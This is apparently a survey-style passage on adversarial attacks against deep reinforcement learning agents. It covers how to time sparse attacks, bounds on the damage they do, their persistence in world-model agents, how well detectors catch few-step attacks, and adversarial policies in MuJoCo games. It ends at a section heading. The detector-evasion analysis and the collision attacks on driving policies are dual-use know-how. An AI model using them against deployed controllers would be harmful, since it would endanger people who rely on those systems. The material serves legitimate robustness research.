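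The rule fails here because the victim's preferences do not match the reward at stake. The wrong action reduces total reward by 6 on the straight and by 10 at the bend, but a victim trained with a discount factor of 0.5 would value these losses at 6 and 5. Short-sighted training could therefore produce such a mismatch. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jianwen Sun and colleagues (not the Sun group behind PA-AD), found something similar when it compared timing rules in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Attacks timed by the preference gap tended to fall on a straight stretch, where the car earned more reward, while the planning attack described below tended to strike on the approach to the corner, where the car was less stable.

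Choosing when to attack is also harder when attacks do damage only in combination. Suppose a car earns 1 for every step it stays on the road, with ten steps to go. A forced swerve from the centre of the lane puts it at the edge, and it steers back if the next step is not attacked. A forced swerve at the edge takes it off the road and ends the episode, with no reward for that step. A single attack does not reduce the return, whichever step the adversary picks, and neither do two attacks three steps apart. Attacking the first two steps cuts the return from 10 to 1. The recursion finds this pair because the value of the first swerve, with two attacks available, includes $W_1$ at the edge, which is 0. An adversary that scored each attack separately would see no damage from a swerve at the centre, so it would never attack.

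These tables are unavailable in Atari games or a driving simulator, so the adversary has to use a learned predictor, a short search or a learned policy instead.

### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues proposed a second attack alongside their preference-gap rule. The enchanting attack tries to bring the victim from its present state to a target state $H$ steps later. At every step, the adversary does the following:

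1. It samples 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions. A video prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, forecasts the frame that each sequence leads to.
2. It ranks the sequences by the pixel distance between the forecast and the target frame, keeps the best 400, fits a probability distribution over actions to them, and samples again. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, runs for five rounds.
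3. It takes the first action of the best sequence and computes a perturbation that makes the victim choose it.
4. It lets the environment respond and plans again from the new state, in case the last perturbation failed.

The search is necessary because a game with six actions has about $10^{31}$ possible 40-step action sequences. The attacker needs information about the victim for the perturbations but not for the prediction network.

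Lin and colleagues generated target states at random to avoid choosing convenient ones. They let the victim play to some point, saved the game, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting state. Then they restored the saved game and tried to steer the victim to that state. For targets up to about 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

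The experiment measures control over the victim rather than damage, since a random target may be harmless. The target may also lie close to where the victim was already going. Lin and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked victim reaches the target, so it is unclear how much of the 70 per cent success rate is due to the attack. The enchanting attack also does not reduce the number of attacked steps, since it may perturb every observation on the way to the target. It improves on the preference gap by planning actions jointly, so it could find the two swerves in a row.

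### The critical point attack

Jianwen Sun and colleagues used prediction to save steps as well. Their critical point attack considers $N$ consecutive attacks and looks $M$ steps ahead, with $M\ge N$:

1. From the current state, a prediction network and the victim's own policy forecast the state $M$ steps later if nobody interferes.
2. For every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, the same network forecasts the state $M$ steps later if the victim takes those actions and then behaves normally.
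3. A function $T$, which the adversary designs for each environment, scores how much danger each forecast state puts the victim in.
4. If $|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})|$, the difference between the attacked and unattacked forecasts, exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, the adversary forces that sequence. Otherwise it waits one step and repeats the search.

In TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The adversary tries 200 steering angles for a single attack and looks three steps ahead. In one example, no angle tried at step 36 would have moved the car far enough off course. The adversary attacked at step 64, where one angle would have done so by step 67. When Jianwen Sun and colleagues carried out the attacks in the simulator, they found that the forecasts had identified the critical moments with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

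For Pong and Breakout, $T$ is the distance between the paddle and the ball times the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's side. One attack was not enough to make the paddle miss, so the attack uses $N = 2$ and $M = 2$. As with the recoverable mistake in the road example, the paddle can make up for one wrong move, but not for two.

The attack approximates the exact recursion by replacing the victim's future return with $T$ after only $M$ steps and the value of waiting with the fixed threshold $\Delta$. It is therefore still a threshold rule, but the threshold applies to forecast damage instead of the victim's preferences. Setting $\Delta$ too low wastes the attack on a mediocre opportunity, and setting it too high may leave the attack unused. Any value from 9 to 56 worked well in Pong, but only values from 23 to 43 did in Breakout.

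The absolute value in the score is also questionable, because an attack that moves a car from the edge back to the centre scores as high as one that moves it from the centre to the edge. The paper describes picking the most damaging sequence, but its printed algorithm returns the first one that exceeds the threshold.

### The antagonist attack

To avoid designing $T$ by hand, Jianwen Sun and colleagues also trained an antagonist by reinforcement learning. This second policy receives the state $s_t$ and outputs a number $p_t$ and a target action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the episode's budget is not exhausted, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes $a'_t$. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's. Sun and colleagues trained separate antagonists for budgets of one to five steps.

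The table gives the number of attacked steps that each method needed for a large reduction in the victim's reward.

| Environment | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not tested | 80 of 400 |
| InvertedPendulum | not tested | 2 | not applicable |
| Hopper | not tested | 1 | not applicable |
| HalfCheetah | not tested | 5 | not applicable |
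| Walker2d | not tested | 3 | not applicable |

The last four are robot-control tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their actions are continuous, so the preference gap does not apply. In the standard versions of three of them, an episode ends when the body or pole falls, so one well-chosen attack can make the victim lose all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. HalfCheetah has no such rule, which may be why it needed the most attacks.

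The antagonist sees only the state $s_t$, not how many attacks it has left. Grand-Clément notes that under a limited budget the best choice in a state generally depends on this number, so the best choice may change between visits to the same state. The antagonist cannot tell these visits apart. During training, the same output also sometimes triggers an attack and sometimes does nothing because the budget is exhausted. These problems may partly explain why the antagonist uses three steps and the critical point attack uses two. Jianwen Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the antagonist's lack of domain knowledge.

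### What the small step counts leave out

The Atari counts cover only part of a game. Jianwen Sun and colleagues say that the antagonist attack needs three steps "in one life cycle". In their preference gap results for Pong, six attacked steps were 9.0 per cent of the total, which implies about 67 steps, far fewer than in a full game. At two attacks per point, the critical point attack would need 42 to make the victim lose all 21 points of a game. The paper contrasts its one or two steps with the 25 per cent that Lin and colleagues reported, but a fairer comparison is two attacks against the five or six that the preference gap needed in the paper's own rerun, which were 9.0 per cent of steps in Pong and 4.5 per cent in Breakout.

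The TORCS result is more impressive because both attacks targeted the same kind of victim over the same 400-step episode. The comparison still favours planning in one respect. A collision ends the episode, and Jianwen Sun and colleagues designed $T$ to detect an approaching collision, whereas the preference gap contains no information about what counts as a collision.

Preparing the attack also takes a lot of data. Jianwen Sun and colleagues trained the prediction network on about 20 million frames collected while the victim was training, whereas an outside adversary would have to gather its own. For Atari, Sun and colleagues gave the network the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen, because images do not directly give quantities such as the ball's position. They also tried scoring forecasts by reward, which would have removed the need for $T$, but the reward predictions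 became unreliable a few steps ahead. The antagonist needs neither a predictor nor $T$, but in the MuJoCo tasks it trained for 8 million frames against the victim. An adversary that attacks at only a few steps to stay unnoticed may find the millions of steps of preparation harder to hide or obtain.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists the computation for both the antagonist and critical point attacks as a single pass through a network after training. This is right for the antagonist attack but too low for the critical point attack, which in TORCS needs about 600 predictions at every time step to look three steps ahead for 200 candidate angles. The number grows exponentially with the number of attacks, since two consecutive attacks would give 40,000 pairs of angles. The survey also describes a method that needs less computation,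 which collects statistics during play to find the most sensitive periods.

Finally, the counts depend on the perturbations succeeding. Jianwen Sun and colleagues used the Carlini and Wagner method, which they credit with a 100 per cent success rate on individual inputs, so $I(s)$ in the recursion contains every action. If perturbation size were tightly limited, $I(s)$ would contain fewer actions, and the adversary might need to attack more often or at different times.

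### Adversaries that know their remaining budget

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gave the learned adversary information that earlier ones lacked, namely the number of attacks left and the action the victim was about to take. It also set the adversary's reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because an adversary trained on the negative of a driving policy's reward can do well just by making the car slow down.

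They tested four driving policies on a left turn across traffic, in episodes of at most 30 steps. The adversary caused collisions in 88 to 98 per cent of episodes, averaging two to three and a half attacks. Attacking at every step caused collisions in 79 to 100 per cent, with 17 to 23 attacks before the episode ended. One of the policies crashed in 20 per cent of episodes without any attack. In lighter traffic the sparse attack succeeded less often, in 64 to 84 per cent of episodes, because the adversary needs a nearby car to exploit.

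Fan and colleagues also measured how much imperfect perturbations weakened the attack. When the adversary could replace the victim's actions outright, it caused collisions in 94 to 100 per cent of episodes in the main test, only slightly more than when it had to perturb the victim's observations. They call their attack black-box, but they computed the perturbations with gradient methods, which need access to the victim's network or a proxy model.

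The adversary needed much less training than the antagonist, only 12,000 steps, in a task whose state consists of a few measurements for the car and its six nearest neighbours. To keep the data useful, Fan and colleagues stopped each training episode as soon as the adversary had used its last attack, so in their algorithm a collision two steps later would earn no reward. This creates an incentive to keep an attack in reserve, which may help to explain why the adversary used only about three per episode whether its budget was five or ten.

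*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) avoids this problem by counting any collision within a set period after an attack. Its adversary also sees its remaining budget and the victim's intended action. It chooses when to attack and which sensor to target. It then replaces the current camera image, or the current speed and route readings, with genuine data from several steps earlier, rather than computing a perturbation. Each input looks normal by itself, but the inputs do not match. The adversary learns which sensor to choose only from steps at which it attacked, so the many steps without an attack do not distort what it learns. Against a PPO driving policy in the CARLA simulator, it caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest alternative, with 17.8 per cent fewer attempts.

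This attack needs no gradients or limit $\varepsilon$ because it uses only old observations. The adversary still has to see the victim's inputs, know how the victim would act on them, and train in a simulator.

Collisions are rare early in training, so an adversary rewarded only for causing them learns slowly. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) uses an expert policy to guide the adversary at first, then phases it out as performance improves. This raised both the collision rate and the attack efficiency by more than 10 per cent over the unguided version. The expert was weaker under small budgets, where good timing matters most. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives its adversary the same two extra pieces of information and trains it together with the driving policy it attacks. In an earlier design, *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the adversary learns only whether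 to attack, and a separate method generates the perturbation.

### Ranking time steps before the attack

An adversary with a simulator can also measure the effect of each attack in advance. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024) does this for CyberStrike, a game in which the victim controls four "blue" hackers and must disable a target in a "red" network. Red nodes defend one another, and a hacker who attacks a defended node is lost for the rest of the game. The victim's observation has 100 components, including what it knows about which node defends which.

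They recorded 10,000 observations and perturbed one component of one observation at a time. Whenever this changed the victim's action, they simulated the rest of the game without further attacks and compared the number of surviving red nodes with the number in an unattacked game. They then ranked the components and the time steps by average difference.

Eight of the ten most damaging components were links in the defence network. The most damaging component shows whether node 3 defends node 2. Hiding this link can make the victim attack node 2 while it is still defended. Attacks on this component at steps 10 and 15 saved the most red nodes, but attacks at the first two steps reduced the number of survivors and so helped the victim. An attack that succeeds in changing the victim's action can therefore be worse for the adversary than no attack. The recursion allows for this by including the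 option to wait.

The simulations estimate the attacking side of the recursion for a budget of one, without a value function or a hand-made measure of danger. The computation required is proportional to the number of action-changing attacks times the average number of steps left in the game. Bissey and colleagues did not try combinations of attacks, because the computation would grow exponentially. Since their ranking scores only single attacks, it would give the swerving car a score of zero at the centre of the lane.

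Other methods look for critical states by replacing the victim's action with a random one. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels a state critical if this replacement causes a large drop in performance. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask, a network that learns which steps can take random actions without changing the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as important.

Random replacement measures the average harm of a wrong action, but an adversary that can choose the action can pick the most harmful one. Suppose the victim has 18 actions in each of two states. In the first state, one action loses 18 points and the rest lose none, so the average loss is 1 point. In the second, every action but the best loses 2 points, so the average loss is about 1.9 points. Random replacement therefore ranks the second state higher, although the adversary can do far less damage there.

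*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) identifies critical states from recorded video and tests them by attacking the victim in those states. On this test, the states it chose were 18.63 per cent better than those chosen by an earlier method.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Learning a schedule is worthwhile only if simpler rules do clearly worse. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a simulated quadrotor. Their adversary jams the channel between controller and machine, so the machine keeps applying the last command it received. They attacked four fixed controllers for each machine, one classical and three learned.

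They compared a learned adversary with periodic jamming and with a greedy rule. The greedy rule uses a number $V(x)$ that measures how far the machine is from balance, and jams only if this number would rise during the next tick of the clock. They also derived a lower bound on the number of jammed ticks. If one jammed tick can multiply $V$ by at most $G^2$, an adversary that starts at $V_0$ and has to reach the danger level $V_{\text{crit}}$ needs

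$$N\ge\frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G}.$$

Against the classical controllers, the lower bound is 9 ticks for the pendulum, 3 for the cart and 5 for the quadrotor. The learned adversary used about 23, 22 and 19 ticks on average. The bound assumes simplified linear dynamics and the worst possible direction of motion, so a much shorter schedule may not exist.

The learned adversary crashed all four controllers on all three machines in every episode. The greedy rule matched the learned adversary's jamming time on the pendulum, whose state has only two components. On the cart, the learned adversary needed less jamming than either simple rule against every controller. Periodic jamming failed in 97 per cent of episodes against the pendulum's classical controller, and the greedy rule failed in 42 per cent against the quadrotor's classical controller. Haroon and colleagues deliberately did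 not impose the greedy condition on their learned adversary. Near balance, blocking a command may not raise $V$ immediately but may still be needed to push the machine out of its safe range later.

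## How much damage a short attack can do and how long it lasts

Haroon and colleagues counted a jamming attack as successful when the machine crashed. Many mistakes an adversary can force are less final than a crash, and the victim recovers part of the loss once the interference stops. The damage from a few attacks therefore depends on what happens after the attacked steps as well as during them.

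### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose the victim reacts only to its current observation, so that it behaves normally again as soon as an attack ends. Let $V$, $Q$ and $A$ be the values, Q-values and advantages of the victim's policy without interference. Let $D$ be the largest loss in expected return from one attacked action, which is the maximum of $-A(s,a)$ over all states $s$ and all actions $a$ that the adversary can force in $s$.

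At every step, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals, on average, the value of the present state plus the advantage of the action taken. If we add these equations over an attacked episode, discounting each step, all the values cancel except the first:

$$V(s_0)-V_{\text{att}}(s_0)=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At a step without an attack, the victim draws its action from its own policy, so the advantage averages zero. Only the $K$ attacked steps remain, and each costs at most $D$. The worst case puts them first, because discounting shrinks whatever comes later:

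$$\text{loss}\;\le\; D\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1})\;=\;D\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, five attacked steps cause a loss of at most about $4.9D$, and an endless attack causes a loss of at most $100D$. Without discounting, $K$ attacked steps cause a loss of at most $KD$.

On the small grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a single attack causes a loss of exactly $D = 1.15$. Two attacks cause a loss of 2.09, below the upper bound of 2.19, because the adversary has to wait one move for the agent to step back beside the trap.

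$D$ has to cover states that the victim reaches only under attack. The car in the earlier example never reaches the edge of the lane by itself, so $D$ computed only from undisturbed driving would be zero, even though two swerves in a row make the car lose 9 of the 10 points.

The size of $D$ matters far more than the rest of the formula. A walking robot that receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely might have a value of 100. If a forced stumble loses it two steps' reward, $D$ is about 2, and five attacks remove at most 10 per cent of the return. If a forced step can make it fall and end the episode, $D$ is 100, and one attack can remove the whole return. The ceiling for five attacks would then be 490, which is more than the total return, so the formula is informative only where a mistake loses fairly little reward. $D$ also depends on the victim's skill. On the same ground, it is larger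 for a robot that never learned to recover from a stumble than for one that did.

Experiments that vary the share of attacked steps show how much this differs between tasks. Sun and colleagues did so with SHIFT, their attack that generates natural-looking false images, against a victim whose defence uses earlier frames to clean each image. The attack spends its budget on the steps where the gap between the victim's best and worst Q-values is among the largest so far. These are the average scores under the version that removes objects from the true scene:

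| Game | No attack | 15% of steps | 25% | 50% | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −12.6 | −14.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | −184.8 |

In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps does 88 per cent of the damage done by attacking every step. In Freeway, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. In Doom, attacking half the steps does only 4 per cent of the damage of a constant attack, although the score under constant attack varied enormously between runs. Pong and Doom may differ because a victim in Doom can repeat a missed shot, whereas a Pong player cannot win back a lost point. If so, only an adversary that attacks constantly could cause serious mistakes in Doom.

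For a team of agents a related bound applies to attacks of finite duration, which belongs with attacks on team members.

### When the error outlasts the attack

The derivation assumed a victim without memory, but many victims have some. Atari policies commonly receive the last four frames together, so an altered frame stays in the victim's input for four decisions. $K$ consecutive altered frames therefore affect $K+3$ decisions, and $K$ widely scattered ones affect $4K$. The ceiling still holds if $K$ counts affected decisions instead of attacked steps and $D$ covers the wrong actions that follow the attack.

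A recurrent victim, which updates an internal state at every step, has no fixed limit of this kind. Zhang and colleagues studied such victims in ARB4WM, their June 2026 benchmark of four agents from the Dreamer family. These agents train their policies on futures predicted by their learned model of the environment. Their internal state has two parts, a memory $h_t$ and an estimate $z_t$ of the present situation. At each step the agent

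1. computes a new memory from the previous memory, estimate and action;
2. predicts from it what the present situation should be;
3. corrects the prediction with the current frame, which gives the new estimate;
4. chooses an action from the memory and the estimate together.

A false frame enters at the third stage and corrupts $z_t$, which feeds into the memory one step later. Even if the next frame is clean, the agent combines it with a wrong memory, so it corrects only part of the error.

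A simple model shows why the spacing of attacks matters. Suppose each false frame adds one unit of error, and each step leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the existing error in place. If the adversary attacks every $n$ steps, the error builds up to a peak of $1/(1-\rho^n)$. With $\rho=0.7$, the peak is 3.3 for attacks on every frame, 2.0 for every second frame, 1.3 for every fourth and 1.1 for every sixth. If the controller tolerates an error of 1.5, only the first two schedules disrupt it.

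Zhang and colleagues compared attack schedules on only four of the benchmark's 20 tasks. They used five white-box attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, such as its action probabilities, its value estimate or its internal state. The table averages results across the five attacks for two of the agents. A score of 1 means full marks at every perturbation size tested, from 0 to 0.12.

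| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Random noise on every frame left these agents with 0.91 and 0.87, so attacking every fourth frame did less harm than constant noise. Performance recovered sharply when the attack went from every second frame to every fourth, which is consistent with clean frames pulling the internal state back toward normal. The recovery also means that an isolated attack does not always cause a lasting failure in a recurrent victim.

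Three of the schedules attack the same number of frames. For both agents, attacking the first half of the episode did the most damage, attacking the second half did the least, and attacking alternate frames did very close to the average of the two. The damage therefore depended more on how early the attacks came than on whether they were consecutive.

The harm done by early attacks is weaker evidence than it looks for Zhang and colleagues' view that errors persist in the agent's internal state. An agent with no memory could show the same pattern, because an early mistake leaves the body in a bad position with more of the episode left in which to lose reward. A cleaner test would restore the correct internal state when the attack stops and measure how much of the later loss disappears.

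Errors can also persist through the environment. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) describes a "time-bomb" attack, which alters one observation, leaves all later ones clean, and tries to change the action a chosen number of steps afterwards. In Pong and Space Invaders it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, but only with a perturbation size above 0.7, which is far too large to hide when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The victim's behaviour can stay changed long after an attack. The change often did little harm to its score, because many paths through a game are about equally good.

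### One burst or scattered moments

Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the adversary attack only a small number of consecutive steps. They consider it unrealistic to assume, as timing rules usually do, that the adversary can strike at any moment of the episode. Their limit suits an adversary with only brief access to a sensor or channel. Their attack, SequΛ, chooses a short window and perturbs every observation within it. On simulated MuJoCo robots, these attacks were as effective as attacks on separate critical moments, and the assumptions behind attacking separate moments failed in some situations.

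Grouped attacks can do more damage than scattered ones because the usual rules for timing attacks score each moment separately. They miss cases like the car's two swerves, where a pause lets the victim recover. With perfect planning, an adversary free to scatter its attacks would never do worse, since it could also choose to group them.

Haroon and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Each tick of jamming can multiply $V(x)$, the measure of how far the machine is from balance, by at most a fixed factor, and each period of normal control shrinks it. For a given number of jammed ticks, their bound therefore allows the most growth when the ticks are consecutive. Because this is only an upper bound, a particular machine may still be easier to topple with a pause.

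Against the classical controllers, the learned adversary found the unbroken block by itself on two of the three systems, the pendulum and the cart. It began jamming on the first tick of every episode and did not pause. Haroon and colleagues compared it with a fixed attacker that always jams from the first tick. The fixed attacker needed 30 ticks on either system to crash at least 95 per cent of episodes. The learned adversary needed more to reach 95 per cent, 34 and 35 ticks, although its averages were 23 and 22.

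The quadrotor, by contrast, crashed in only 91 per cent of episodes when jammed for the first 80 ticks, while the learned adversary needed 31 ticks to crash it in 95 per cent. The adversary typically waited one tick and then split its jamming into 1.8 blocks on average. A quadrotor can fail by tilting too far, drifting sideways or leaving its height range, and Haroon and colleagues think these several ways to fail gave the adversary more to exploit.

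Choosing when to jam also helped the adversary against some controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which reduce communication by choosing how long to wait before sending the next command. Against one of these on the cart, the adversary in one episode waited 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell. On average it needed 0.40 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.61 for fixed bursts and 0.91 for the greedy rule. But on the quadrotor, fixed bursts needed less jamming than the adversary did against two of the three learned controllers, about 0.6 seconds compared with more than 1. The timing of the bursts happened to match the timing of the controllers' updates.

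These attacks block commands and do not alter observations, so the tick counts do not apply to attacks that use false images. All three machines can crash, but under the simplified dynamics, crashing a typical one takes at least the minimum number of jammed ticks derived earlier. An adversary with a smaller budget cannot cause this irreversible damage there, because it never reaches the states where $D$ equals the whole remaining return.

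### Whether fewer attacks are harder to detect

Work on few-step attacks often treats attacking at fewer steps as a way to avoid detection. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes the whole category as concerned with timing, sparsity and stealth. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* claims, without testing it, that constant noise easily triggers detection, and attributes a similar argument to Lin and colleagues. The claim is plausible, but whether it is true depends on what the detector measures.

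Some detectors judge each frame separately. He and colleagues gave two of them 1,000 altered frames from each attack and reported the fraction caught. This measures how conspicuous a frame is and leaves out how many frames the adversary alters. If a detector catches each false frame independently with probability $q$, it catches at least one of $K$ with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

Sun and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, designed to recognise artificially generated images. It flagged 98 per cent of ordinary generated frames from Pong but only 3.2 per cent of those from the object-removing version of SHIFT. If each frame is flagged independently at that lower rate, the chance of at least one flag is 15 per cent for five frames and 96 per cent for a hundred, so an adversary who attacks fewer frames is less likely to be detected. These figures overstate the detector's usefulness,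 because neighbouring frames resemble each other and their flags are therefore not independent, and because a single flag means little if the detector sometimes flags clean frames too.

Other detectors compare each frame with the ones before it. Sun and colleagues tried two on Freeway, both of which measure how much the image changes from one step to the next:

- One raises the alarm after three unusual changes in a row. A single false frame causes only two, one on the way in and one on the way out, so this detector cannot catch it however extreme it is.
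- The other, known as CUSUM, adds up the amount by which each change exceeds an allowance of 1.5 and raises the alarm when the total passes 3. A steady change of 1.6 per step triggers it at the 31st step, so a five-step attack of that size escapes. A single jump above 4.5 triggers it at once.

Both detectors flagged PA-AD, the director-and-actor attack, at a perturbation size of 15/255 but missed it at 1/255. Sun and colleagues tested the detectors only on the version of SHIFT that attacks every step, and both missed it. The experiment shows that perturbation size and realism affect detection, but it did not measure the effect of attacking less often.

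Attacking less often can make an attack easier to detect, because each switch between true and false frames may introduce an inconsistency. For this reason, the version of SHIFT that generates a whole drive keeps generating frames between its attacks, and Sun and colleagues note that a single true frame could expose it. A defence called visual foresight also looks for inconsistencies. It predicts the current frame from the previous three and the actions taken, then checks whether the predicted and received frames lead to different Q-values. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports that, in tests on Pong with a perturbation size of 0.01, this defence restored the full score of 21 against perturbations computed afresh for each input. Against one type of perturbation that stayed the same throughout, the victim still scored −21. This may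 be because the constant perturbation also contaminated the frames used for the prediction, so the check found no inconsistency. An isolated false frame after clean ones would lack this protection, because the prediction would be based on true frames.

The same paper proposes a detector, AD³, that monitors actions instead of images. It estimates how likely each action is to follow the previous one and checks for changes in that pattern. Five altered actions in an episode of 1,000 directly affect at most ten of the 999 consecutive pairs, so a detector of this kind should have trouble detecting attacks with small budgets unless the attack also changes how the victim behaves afterwards.

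The most explicit result on intermittent attacks comes from Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary replaces the victim's observations with ones simulated from its own imperfect model of the environment. The detector compares the Q-value of each action with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next observed state. Random variation averages out over many visits, while errors in the adversary's model leave a persistent gap. If the adversary attacks a fraction $\nu$ of the time, detection without false alarms requires

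$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon,$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest gap that the adversary's errors cause in any state, and $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in the victim's own Q-values. With $\Phi_{\min}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the victim's Q-values must be accurate to within 0.26 to catch a constant attack, and to within 0.013 to catch one that is active 5 per cent of the time.

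Rani and Franceschetti present this as proof that detection works against intermittent attacks. The proof covers only an adversary that keeps attacking, because the guarantee holds as the number of observations grows without limit. If the adversary attacks five times and then stops, $\nu=0$ and the condition fails. Their simulations, on a random walk with 11 positions, include no intermittent attacks. However, the detector averages separately for each state and action and uses the largest gap. An adversary whose timing rule always picks the same critical state would attack a large share of the visits to that state, so the detector might catch it there even if the overall $\nu$ is small.

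None of these experiments varies the number of attacked steps while holding the perturbation fixed, which is the comparison the claim needs.

Even a reliable detector takes time to respond. If it stops the attack after $\tau$ attacked steps, the upper bound on the loss holds with $\tau$ in place of $K$, so a victim without memory loses at most about $3D$ when the delay is three steps. That is tolerable where mistakes do little harm. But the critical point attack needs only two attacked steps to make a Pong player miss the ball, so an alarm on the third step comes too late to prevent the miss.

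## Attacking through the behaviour of another agent

The attacks described so far falsify the victim's observations or block its commands. A rival player or another driver can rarely do either, but the victim watches what they do and reacts to it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker can exploit this reaction. They trained simulated robots that beat skilled opponents while lying on the ground. They used the term "adversarial policy" for a policy that makes a victim fail just by acting in the same environment.

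### How freezing the victim turns a game into a decision process

A two-player Markov game is a Markov decision process with a second decision maker. In state $s$, the victim picks an action $a$, the adversary picks an action $b$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Each player has its own reward. Learning to play such a game is usually hard because each player's best policy depends on the other's, and both policies change during training.

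Freezing the victim removes this difficulty, just as it gave the per-step adversary an ordinary decision process to solve:

1. The victim's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is fixed, so its action in any state is a draw from a fixed distribution. To the adversary it is one more source of chance, like dice.
2. Averaging over that draw gives a transition rule that depends only on the state and the adversary's action:

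$$p_\alpha(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

3. The same averaging gives the adversary's reward, $r_\alpha(s,b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,R_\alpha(s,a,b)$.
4. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard training algorithm can search for the best attack.

Like SA-RL, the attack is black-box, because training needs only samples from $p_\alpha$, and every game against the victim supplies one. A victim that remembers earlier observations complicates the attack, because the state then has to include the contents of the victim's memory, which the adversary cannot see.

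An adversarial policy only has to beat its victim, so it can be easy for other players to beat. Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. The adversary's best policy is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a fifth. Rock and scissors would both lose more often than they win. Another player could beat this adversary by always playing scissors. A victim that played each move a third of the time would leave nothing to exploit. When both players do this, the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone.

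In this attack, the victim's policy receives the true state, and the adversary's choice $b$ is an input to the environment's transition rule. The per-step adversary instead chose a false observation to give to the policy.

No limit $\varepsilon$ applies to an opponent, so it can greatly change what the victim sees, for example by falling over. But it can make these changes only through its own actions, and only as fast as it can move. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can't make a building vanish from a car's camera image. A trader can place orders that appear in the victim's market data, but can't alter anyone else's orders. An opponent also has to follow the rules, so a sumo wrestler that collapses to confuse its rival loses the match.

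### Robots that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another team had published for two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. That team had trained the policies for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

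In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of episodes, while the adversary did so in 86 per cent. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the adversary played goalkeeper. It never stood up either, but it did better than ordinary goalkeepers against most of the kickers.

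Under the original sumo rules, a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it earned a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, so that an attack without contact could win. Because a player that falls loses, the adversary in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of episodes. The adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of episodes against the other two victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. It performed poorly in Sumo Ants, the same game with four-legged bodies.

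The 86 per cent comes from the best of five training runs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) repeated the training from eight starting points in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the adversary won just over half its episodes on average, barely more often than an ordinary blocker. They attribute the difference to the choice of starting points. An attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best one, so the best run is the better guide to the victim's vulnerability. The average indicates how reliably a single attempt will succeed.

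### Why the runner falls over

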